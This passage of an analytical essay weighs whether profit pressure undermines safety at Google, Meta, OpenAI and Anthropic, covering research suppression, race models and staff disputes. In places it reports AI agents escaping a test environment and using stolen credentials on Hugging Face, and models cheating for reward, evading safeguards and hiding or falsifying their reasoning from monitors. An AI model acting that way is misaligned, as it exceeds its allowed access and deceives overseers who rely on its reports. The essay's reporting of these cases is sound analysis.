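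In the documents De and colleagues studied, the usual remedies for catastrophic risk are tests, attacks on the company's own models to find weaknesses, monitoring, expert committees and gradual release. Companies can do all of this with their own staff while they keep selling the product. OpenAI described gradual release as a way for society to adjust and for the company to learn what it couldn't learn in a laboratory. That may well be true, but it is also a reason to start selling earlier. Remedies for present harms, such as compensation or paying for copyrighted material, more often cost the company money directly.

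Expertise could explain much of this, since engineers tend to propose engineering remedies. De and colleagues found that the companies also favoured enforceable requirements to publish their risk policies and test results. These rules make a company easier to criticise, but following them is cheap compared with liability for a major accident.

The most expensive remedy for catastrophic risk is to slow down or stop. Anthropic supports a slowdown, but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that it won't slow down alone. It will accept outside evaluators on its own but wants the other measures to apply to the whole industry. As in the safeguard example, a company that acts alone loses sales to rivals, which a joint slowdown would prevent. A company interested only in profit would therefore prefer a joint slowdown, but so would a sincere one that expected less careful rivals to take the lead. Amodei's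 2017 podcast is weak evidence of sincerity, since he was hoping for cooperation between developers years before he had Anthropic's profits to protect.

Liability is a better test, because a liability law would apply to every developer in a country, so none would fall behind its domestic rivals by obeying. A company that objects to costly safety measures only because of the race should find such a law easier to accept than pausing alone. Google instead advised governments to be cautious. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a critical post that accuses Anthropic of opposing independent agencies, whistleblower protections and enforcement before harm occurs while presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight. That is an opponent's account, and a company can object to a badly written rule in good faith. But if the accusation is accurate,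 fear of falling behind competitors doesn't fully explain the objections, since most of these rules would apply to the competitors too.

Alexander's comparison of what leaders said about AI's dangers before and after they had companies could also be made for the remedies they favoured. If Amodei, Altman and others supported strict liability or outside enforcement before they ran AI companies and opposed it afterwards, while their fears stayed the same, profit would be a likely reason. But they might also have changed their minds because running a company taught them what rules cost and how badly some rules work.

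## Google and Meta: company control over research on harms

A technology company's scientists normally need approval from someone else in the company before they can publish a paper. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) notes that these scientists also work under broad non-disclosure agreements. Counts of published papers can't show what happens during approval, but disputes at Google and Meta have revealed some of it through drafts, internal messages, sworn statements and court rulings.

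Critics tend to use "burying research" for three different ways a company can control research on harms. It can stop a finding by refusing publication, ending the study or deleting the data. It can soften the wording, so that the published finding sounds less serious or no longer names the company's product. Or it can keep its researchers from asking the question at all, in which case there is nothing to leak and even the company doesn't learn the answer.

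### Google's review of sensitive topics

Google's standard review checks papers for problems such as disclosed trade secrets. In 2020 the company added another review for "sensitive topics", according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters investigation based on internal messages and interviews. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. The sensitive topics also included China, the oil industry, religion, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services.

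Some of these subjects call for care from anyone, since a clumsy paper on sorting people by race can do harm itself. Bias in Google's services is different, because Google's scientists are unusually well placed to study it and Google has the most to lose from the results. Consulting lawyers before a project starts could also end it before there is anything to publish. Reuters reported no such case, though, and its best evidence concerns wording. It described three papers that changed during review:

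| Subject | Draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | Concerns about "disinformation", unfair results and "political polarization", with a mention of YouTube | A claim that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content"; no Google products |
| AI that repeats its training data | The finding, plus ways it could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law | The finding without the legal risks |
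| AI for understanding a foreign language | A reference to mistakes by Google Translate | A softer reference, with a separate mention of fixing "inaccurate translations" |

The first change is the most serious, because it turned a list of dangers into a list of benefits. Shortly before publication, a senior manager had told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges. Reuters didn't trace every change to the manager, but one researcher told the reviewers that the authors had removed all references to Google products.

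The paper on training data reflects better on Google's review. It took more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers, but Google still published the unwelcome finding that AI can reproduce personal data and a page from a Harry Potter novel. The published paper left out the researchers' opinions on copyright law. A lawyer could fairly object to computer scientists giving such opinions, but omitting them also helped Google, since a plaintiff might have quoted them.

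### The Gebru dispute

A dispute in December 2020 came closer to keeping a finding from being published. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a 12-person AI ethics team at Google. Gebru says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper arguing that large language models could disadvantage marginalised groups. Google says it accepted her resignation and made it take effect sooner. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired Gebru for refusing to retract published work, but she says the order came before publication.

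Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, said the paper dwelt on potential harms without discussing efforts to address them. An academic reviewer might make the same complaint, but would normally ask for the missing discussion to be added. Dean's explanation, as Insurance Journal reported it, didn't cover why a revision wouldn't have been enough. Google was building AI into its services at the time, so it also had a commercial reason to dislike the paper. This evidence doesn't show which reason was decisive, and Reuters couldn't determine whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review.

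Dean also pointed out that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, so the company allowed a lot of such research. But he didn't say how many of the papers criticised something Google sold. Mitchell complained that if Google blocked papers for reasons unrelated to scientific quality, "we're getting into a serious problem of censorship".

### Tighter rules at Google DeepMind

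In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals, according to a summary of the report in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

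Holding back a new training method for six months is ordinary protection of a trade secret and hides no harm. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also describes decisions that are harder to explain this way. Researchers said DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, as one would expect from a company worried about sales, but also work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Publishing a rival's flaws would seem to help Google, so perhaps managers feared retaliation or preferred to warn OpenAI privately.

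The new rules may have contributed to the decline in DeepMind's publications that Strauss and colleagues found, although that decline had begun by 2024. The rules also make future counts of papers harder to interpret.

### Meta's studies of its own users

In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, released internal documents describing the company's research on how its platforms affected people. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) recounts newspaper reports that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health and body image, especially among girls. The documents are good evidence that Meta studied these harms and kept the findings private. They also count in Meta's favour to a degree, since a company that cared about neither the harm nor the risk of exposure would not have needed to do the research.

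A 2020 study code-named Project Mercury is harder to judge because the allegations about it come from US school districts that are suing Meta. Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effects of giving up Facebook. After a week without it, participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents cited in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The school districts say that Meta neither published the findings nor pursued the research, and Carrier Management (2025) also reports that Meta called off further work.

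The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) reports that Meta's spokesman blamed a flawed method. According to Legal Reader, he later said that the study was a pilot meant to overcome "expectation effects" and had failed to do so. Such effects are a real problem because people who quit Facebook know they have quit, and if they have read that Facebook is bad for them, they may report feeling better even if they don't. Meta may have been making the same point internally when it said that an "existing media narrative" had influenced the results.

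Some of Meta's staff didn't accept it. One researcher wrote privately that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", and another employee compared keeping quiet to the behaviour of the tobacco industry, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media’s Mental Health Impact*. A company can also publish a flawed study and explain its flaws, or run a better one. Some of the flaws may even understate the harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that studies of short breaks from a platform can miss damage that builds up over years.

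### Children in virtual reality

In September 2025, six current and former Meta researchers publicly alleged that Meta had tightened its control over research after Haugen's disclosures. Two of them testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, said that each researcher on a sensitive subject had a legal partner who had to approve plans, data and reports at every stage. Savage (2025), in *Statement of Cayce Savage*, gave a similar account, adding that Meta told researchers the restrictions were for their own protection. Savage doubted that reports from early 2022 could have been approved under the restrictions in place by 2023.

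Their testimony covers all three acts. One of Sattizahn's first studies of Meta's virtual reality (VR) headsets found that 44% of users had experienced harm in the previous three weeks. Much of this was rudeness, which 39% reported, but 14% reported physical sexual advances. Sattizahn says that although his data singled out Meta, the company told him to present the harm as an industry-wide problem.

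The same research found that harm in VR had caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. According to Sattizahn, Meta then removed the questions about psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers "too risky" to know. Savage, who worked on children's safety in VR, was told not to investigate what kinds of harm children experienced, and so could not give the Senate a percentage. The testimony about children relies on what Savage saw in VR, heard from teenagers and parents, and read in reviews. This is good evidence that abuse happens, but not of how often.

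The alleged deletion took place in Germany, where Sattizahn's team learned that adults were demanding sex acts and nude photos from children in VR. He says Meta ordered him to erase the evidence. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he quotes Meta's reply that privacy rules require it to delete information collected from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. He answers that the researchers interviewed a mother rather than her child, collected nothing that would identify the child, and had the mother's consent. According to Engadget's *Meta reportedly suppressed research about how dangerous its VR headsets are*, the researchers say she had signed a contract at the start.

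Sattizahn may be too confident about the law, because a recording of an identifiable mother talking about her child could count as data about that child. But privacy would explain deleting the recording better than losing the finding, because a researcher could remove the family's details and still report that children had received sexual demands.

Meta called the central claims at the hearing "nonsense", MyJoyOnline reports. It said it had no blanket ban on research about children under 13 and had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in VR since 2022. It also disputed that lawyers could approve or reject projects, and said they never edited results. Sattizahn replied that the whistleblowers had done many of those studies themselves, and that lawyers had edited the results in nearly all of his reports after 2021. Earlier drafts of the reports could settle the dispute over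 editing. The number of studies settles very little, because the two sides disagree about which questions researchers could ask.

Legal caution can't explain everything in the testimony. When Meta decided to open Horizon Worlds, its main VR app, to children and to people on phones and computers, Sattizahn asked for safety research first. He says leadership told him the company would launch without it to "boost user engagement". This is one former employee's account of one decision, but if he is right, safety and growth conflicted directly and Meta chose growth, as the strong claim predicts.

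### Are the lawyers' instructions evidence of fraud?

A company can usually keep conversations with its lawyers confidential, but not if it used their advice to commit a crime or fraud. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court applied this exception to advice Meta's lawyers had given its researchers. She wrote that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research, and had done so specifically to limit Meta's liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*.

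This is the strongest evidence that Meta altered research for legal reasons, because it comes from the lawyers' own messages. Williams found probable cause, which requires much less than proof at trial, so the ruling doesn't establish that Meta committed fraud. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports Meta's response that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed". That could be true even if the lawyers softened findings or prevented new ones.

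According to *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026), Williams refused to reconsider the ruling. In July 2026 an appeals court left it in place because it saw no "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). That test is hard for Meta to meet, so the decision doesn't mean the appeals judges would have ruled as Williams did.

Federal judges in California have been more sympathetic to Meta. In January 2026, one declined to apply the crime-fraud exception to certain documents about research on young users, according to Field's *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (2026). Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that in June a magistrate judge protected messages in which Meta's lawyers urged changes to a slide deck, but ordered the company to hand over more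 versions of the deck. The states suing Meta could then compare the versions to see what had changed, much as Reuters did with Google's papers.

Business groups supported Meta in the District of Columbia case. LCJ's *In re Meta Platforms, Inc and Instagram, LLC v. District of Columbia* stresses that companies rely on candid advice about legal risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* cites a guide for company lawyers called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell". Meta's lawyers may therefore have been giving fairly standard advice. That makes deliberate fraud less likely, but it also suggests that lawyers at many other companies give similar advice.

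### How lawsuits make knowledge expensive

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in a trial over social media harms, and both said they would appeal. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from predators, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). PBS NewsHour's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* notes that the New Mexico evidence included internal reports and messages about child safety.

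JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that in August Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas in a separate deal. The main deal, which needed court approval, also included time limits for teenagers, an independent auditor and a ban on misleading statements about safety features, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The payments run over ten years. If spread evenly, the $17.1 billion would equal less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year.

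The deal ended the states' trial early, so its jury never decided whether Meta had hidden its research. Meta also settled with a teenager during another trial that autumn, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The cases have mostly added evidence about what a company pays for harm and for knowing about it. The District of Columbia's attorney general, Brian Schwalb, accused Meta of calling its products safe when "its own internal research" had confirmed the opposite, News From The States reports. The states had begun investigating after the newspaper stories about that research.

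A company that has watched this happen has a reason not to find out about harms. In the safeguard example, suppose the safeguard cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%, and an accident costs the company 100 if nobody there knew of the danger but 500 if an internal study had warned of it. Without the study, the company doesn't buy the safeguard and expects to lose 10 (10% of 100). With the study, it buys the safeguard for 20 and expects to lose another 25 (5% of 500), for a total of 45. The study therefore leaves the company 35 worse off, even though it lowers the expected cost to society, including the price of the safeguard, from 100 to 70.

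This complicates Armstrong's proposal for more liability. If the extra liability falls mainly on companies that knew of a danger, it gives companies a reason not to look for dangers. Making them pay whether or not they knew would remove that incentive, and courts can already hold a company responsible for dangers it should have known about. Most of Meta's disputed research concerned social media and VR, not chatbots, but wrongful-death claims over chatbots give AI companies' lawyers much the same reason to worry about what internal studies might find.

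### Does review treat good and bad news alike?

A company can have legitimate reasons to check a paper, such as protecting trade secrets and privacy or ensuring quality. If quality is the real reason, reviewers should be as strict with flattering results as with embarrassing ones. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think Meta's published research fails this test. In a study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one like it less than 10% of the time. Studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election used a stricter standard, which adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

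In the election study, people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015 before adjusting for multiple outcomes and 0.076 after. The researchers therefore treated the result as non-significant, but it would have been significant under the well-being study's test. Adjusting for multiple outcomes is good practice, so the well-being study's more lenient test needs explaining. Two studies picked by critics don't establish a general double standard, and Meta took part in the election research without knowing how it would turn out.

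Bak-Coleman and colleagues also know of no published Facebook study of a safety measure that failed or made things worse. Facebook has fought hate speech for most of its existence, and it would be surprising if everything it tried had worked. Academic journals also prefer successes, so the company may not be solely responsible for the lack of such studies.

### What leaks and lawsuits leave out

Like other publicly known conflicts, these cases come mostly from people with a grievance or a lawsuit, so they probably make the companies look worse than a full record would. Lawyers for the school districts, for example, naturally quoted the most damaging messages they could find. Non-disclosure agreements, legal privilege and fear have the opposite effect, because they keep damaging information from coming out. Savage, for instance, felt that pressing Meta to study harm to children meant risking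 the job.

The three acts also leave different amounts of evidence. Softening is the best documented at both companies because it leaves drafts that anyone who obtains them can compare. Stopping a study leaves data and people who worked on it, but the reason for stopping is usually disputed, as with Project Mercury. When a company avoids a question, the only evidence may be someone's memory of a meeting. The known cases therefore probably understate how often companies avoid questions, and the sworn testimony from Meta suggests that this may be the most harmful of the three acts.

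A fairer test would follow a random sample of research proposals, including rejected ones, from the first plan to the final paper, along with the reviewers' comments. After the whistleblowers came forward, US senators made a request closer to this, asking Meta for all its research, communications and policies on its internal research initiatives, according to a letter from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office.

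## OpenAI and Anthropic: safety commitments under commercial pressure

Google and Meta were large, profitable businesses long before AI safety became a public concern. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with concerns about what AI might do, so they are the hardest test for the strong claim. If the need for revenue overrides safety concerns even there, it probably does so almost everywhere. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, though some former employees said personal conflicts between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part.

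### Why a company that fears catastrophe may still race

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic could believe their own warnings about AI and still move fast. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why. In the model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, which is worth an enormous amount. Safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe but slows the company down, and a catastrophe hurts every company, whoever caused it.

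The main result is that more competitors make the race more dangerous. As companies enter, each shifts a larger share of its resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher chance of catastrophe. Once there are more than a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it.

An example with invented numbers shows how two companies can keep racing to build AGI even though both would be better off if neither did. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, which each company counts as a loss of 400, including everything its leaders care about and their own lives. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains 100. Each company has an even chance of winning, so racing brings an expected gain of 35 (half of 70% of 100) and an expected loss of 120 (30% of 400), for a total of −85. A company that drops out while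 the other continues gives up the expected gain but still faces the catastrophe, so its total is −120. Dropping out on its own would leave a company better off only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe below about 21%, perhaps because the remaining company no longer had to hurry.

Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, that companies in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". A decision to race is therefore weak evidence of what a company's leaders believe. It is also weak evidence of greed, because the prize can be money or, for people who consider themselves more careful than their rivals, having a careful company build the first AGI. The model does support Armstrong's argument about effects, since replacing a greedy chief executive with a sincere one may not slow a company much while its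 rivals keep racing.

The number of competitors matters most for policy. In the model, giving each company more resources always speeds up AGI. It can also make AGI safer when there are few companies, because they spend some of the extra on safety, but it raises the risk when there are many. The model also supports some mergers and a cautious public AI project. A large AI company would ask for a race with fewer, richer companies anyway, so anyone who uses the model to defend mergers needs good evidence that they would make the real race safer.

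Two further results are directly relevant to OpenAI and Anthropic. If one company can convince the others that it will go slowly, they should slow down too. A company may also want industry-wide rules simply because they relieve it of the pressure to keep up, so a call for regulation isn't necessarily motivated by the public interest.

### How much one company's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives numerical estimates for a related model, in which three companies move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they take 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If they share a limit on the computing power used to make AI more capable, set at the level that is best for them as a group, they take 69 months and the risk is 4.1%. More safety research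 without a slowdown reduces the risk much less. If every company devoted a quarter of its computing power to safety research, the risk would still be 53.6%.

Gan explains the gap by asking how much a month's delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard, the danger added up month by month, before a company accepted the delay. If the three companies decided together, a 0.25% reduction would be enough to make up for getting the benefits later. A company that decides alone counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, so it requires a 0.75% reduction. Fear of losing the contest raises the figure to 8.3%.

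Gan got that last figure by assuming that racing companies put half of their computing power into research on more capable models, then calculating how strong the contest would have to be to explain that share. It is not a measurement of how competitive the industry is. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development. With a starting risk of 25%, the contest still explains a large part of the gap, but less than before. The numbers illustrate how competition could matter more than the other forces in the model, if the danger is anywhere near that large.

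Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that one company's example will lead others to slow down. When one company slows down, its rivals slow down by less, and depending on what the winner gets, they may not slow down at all. Gan also doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed in September 2026, will slow the race. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

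Experimental evidence is consistent with this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simplified race in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Unlike companies, they had no board, safety team or public promise to keep. But if companies behave similarly, they are most likely to drop a commitment when a rival overtakes them, whatever their leaders thought when they made it.

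### OpenAI's safety teams and David Robinson's resignation

OpenAI promised one of its safety teams a fifth of its computing power and dissolved the team in 2024. It closed another team in February 2026. A promise of computing power means more than most statements about safety, because chips that run safety experiments can't train the next product or serve customers at the same time. A fifth is also a large share compared with Gan's scenario, in which companies start out using 5% of their computing power for safety research.

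A company that closes a team may continue its work by spreading the members among other teams, where they could have more influence on products than they had as a separate group. But frequent reorganisations had the opposite effect on the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, who lost the working relationships they depended on. The best evidence would be the share of computing power that OpenAI used for safety before and after each closure, which would show whether the company cut back on safety or mostly reorganised the work.

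David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company after three and a half years. In an Atlantic essay published on 3 October 2026, he wrote that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He criticises how OpenAI works rather than how it is organised. He thinks its rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and he wants AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

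He mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI has defended gradual release as a way to learn what it can't learn in a laboratory, and both can be right. Trial and error is a good way to make a product safer as long as each error is small enough to recover from, so the disagreement is about how large the next error could be.

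Robinson's example was a break-in at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. They used stolen credentials to get information for a task from Hugging Face's servers. The break-in supports Robinson's point about scale because it harmed a company that had no part in the test. It is weaker evidence about profit because the failure happened during internal testing rather than after a hurried launch. Engineers used to fixing software after release might also favour trial and error even without commercial pressure.

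### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". It didn't identify the information or the organisation that had allegedly received it.

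The three researchers answered a week later in an open letter. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that they addressed it to three of OpenAI's oversight groups and denied mishandling anything. They also feared that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to do things that had been a normal part of the job.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives more of each side's account. Korbak wrote that the reason he heard for his dismissal was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on promises to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes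 OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust.

These accounts are partly compatible. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule because they thought safety required it, and OpenAI may have dismissed them for breaking it. A document that helps an outside evaluator can also help a competitor. Neither side is neutral. OpenAI has legal and commercial reasons to disclose little of what its investigation found. The researchers know what they shared, but they have reputations to defend and may not know everything the investigators saw.

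Knowing what was shared would settle part of the dispute. It would also help to know how OpenAI treats employees who are equally careless with information that doesn't embarrass it, for example when talking to a supplier or business customer. If it usually gives them a warning, the confidentiality rule is a poor explanation for the three dismissals, but if it usually dismisses them, the researchers' explanation becomes less likely.

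The effect on the remaining staff depends less on OpenAI's motive. Even if the company acted entirely in good faith, an employee who reads about the case and doesn't know what staff were allowed to share may tell METR less than before. Balesni's work makes the case especially sensitive, because companies can agree to keep their systems open to monitoring only if their researchers can discuss how to do it.

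### Anthropic's strategy and its limits

Anthropic's leaders have an unusually explicit theory of how profit and safety fit together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei acknowledged that a race driven by commercial incentives can worsen AI's risks, and wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". His proposed answer is a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and competitors copy its safety practices.

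Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that when people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This is the kind of business case that ethics staff make inside companies, applied to a whole industry. It should work well for practices that job candidates care about and can see from outside, but badly for safeguards that they have never heard of or that are more expensive for a company than losing a few recruits.

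Amodei admits that the strategy works best when Anthropic is in the lead, but that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Ordinary competitive moves are therefore weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. Amodei says that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Such sacrifices are the right kind of evidence for the theory, but each case has to be judged separately, because a chief executive naturally remembers the sacrifices better than the opportunities the company took.

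Anthropic lost revenue by refusing terms that the Pentagon wanted. The pressure came from a customer rather than a competitor, so the company couldn't easily justify giving in as a way to stay ahead. The government also makes the rules for AI companies, so angering it can hurt a company beyond the loss of one contract.

In February 2026, however, Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing more capable models. The competition model may explain why such rules are fragile. A promise to go slowly can hold back competitors only if they believe it, and a company that can rewrite its promise will have trouble convincing them. If they don't slow down, keeping the promise puts the company at a greater disadvantage and protects the public less. Even a company that sincerely cares about safety could then decide to change its rules, for the same reasons as one that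 cares mainly about profit.

Amodei made a newer promise in his November essay. He thinks AI can be built safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic itself would judge whether that condition had been met. The auditors and agents in the experiments on bias shifted their judgements towards their clients without noticing, and Anthropic's leaders have far more at stake than a three-dollar bonus. A rule with a published threshold that outsiders could check would depend less on their judgement.

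### The stock listing and Jacob Coxon's resignation

According to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81 billion. Nolan reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day. Mills had pointed out in September that Anthropic and OpenAI would need to keep offering better models to justify such valuations. After the listing, Amodei promised not to yield to commercial or political pressure and not to speed up a model's training or release without enough confidence in its safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026).

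More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable ones. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned in September and had warned that Anthropic was behaving recklessly by continuing to develop advanced AI.

Coxon probably lost millions, which suggests that he is sincere but doesn't make him right about the risk. He also alleges recklessness, and a company's leaders can be reckless because they are overconfident or afraid of a rival, even if they don't care about the share price. Anthropic's promises also need to be judged separately from its incentives. The company knows details about its safeguards that Coxon no longer does, but it also has a financial interest in supporting its share price.

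People Anthropic once counted as allies have also criticized it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Adler was relaying other people's opinions, and some of them may think so simply because Anthropic is ahead. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to show that careful AI development can succeed commercially, and that it remained true to that vision.

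Three former employees and two people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, but it now has more than 5,000 employees. Hiring thousands of people for sales, engineering and operations probably lowers the share of employees who joined because they feared a catastrophe. Profit is still part of the explanation because the growth is commercial, but a safety culture can weaken this way without anyone deciding to care less about safety.

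### Staff fears about unreleased models

Five days after the listing, Mills (2026) published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside both companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the most capable internal models can be released safely. Some think researchers will solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

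The sources described two technical problems. Both companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by getting around safeguards. Researchers have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than their developers would be able to trick them.

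Researchers and employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. Only the first accusation is about profit, since executives who have lost touch might release a dangerous model because they think it is safe. That accusation was still a prediction, because the models in question hadn't been released. Two dozen people are a small part of two large companies, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

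Even so, these sources know more than most critics. They have heard the internal arguments about particular models, and some know firsthand what releasing them could mean. Their fears also fit what OpenAI and Anthropic say in public. Altman has praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe.

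One option under discussion is to keep the strongest models inside the companies. This would cost them some revenue, but Mills notes that they could still offer outside access through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. They could also use the models for their own research and improve the next ones faster. A company that holds back a release but uses the model to build its successor therefore gives up little speed. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that responsibility begins in training.

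The spokesperson added that Anthropic "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Both statements leave the companies free to carry on as before, so their commitment to safety has to be judged by what they do.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief could copy to obtain the whole model. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and that the company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

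*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. A hundred people are only about 2% of the company, but they come from the much smaller teams that build its models. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley argued that these transfers make the announcement more than a delay. The transfers may be a larger sacrifice than the delay, because the staff will stay in their new jobs indefinitely.

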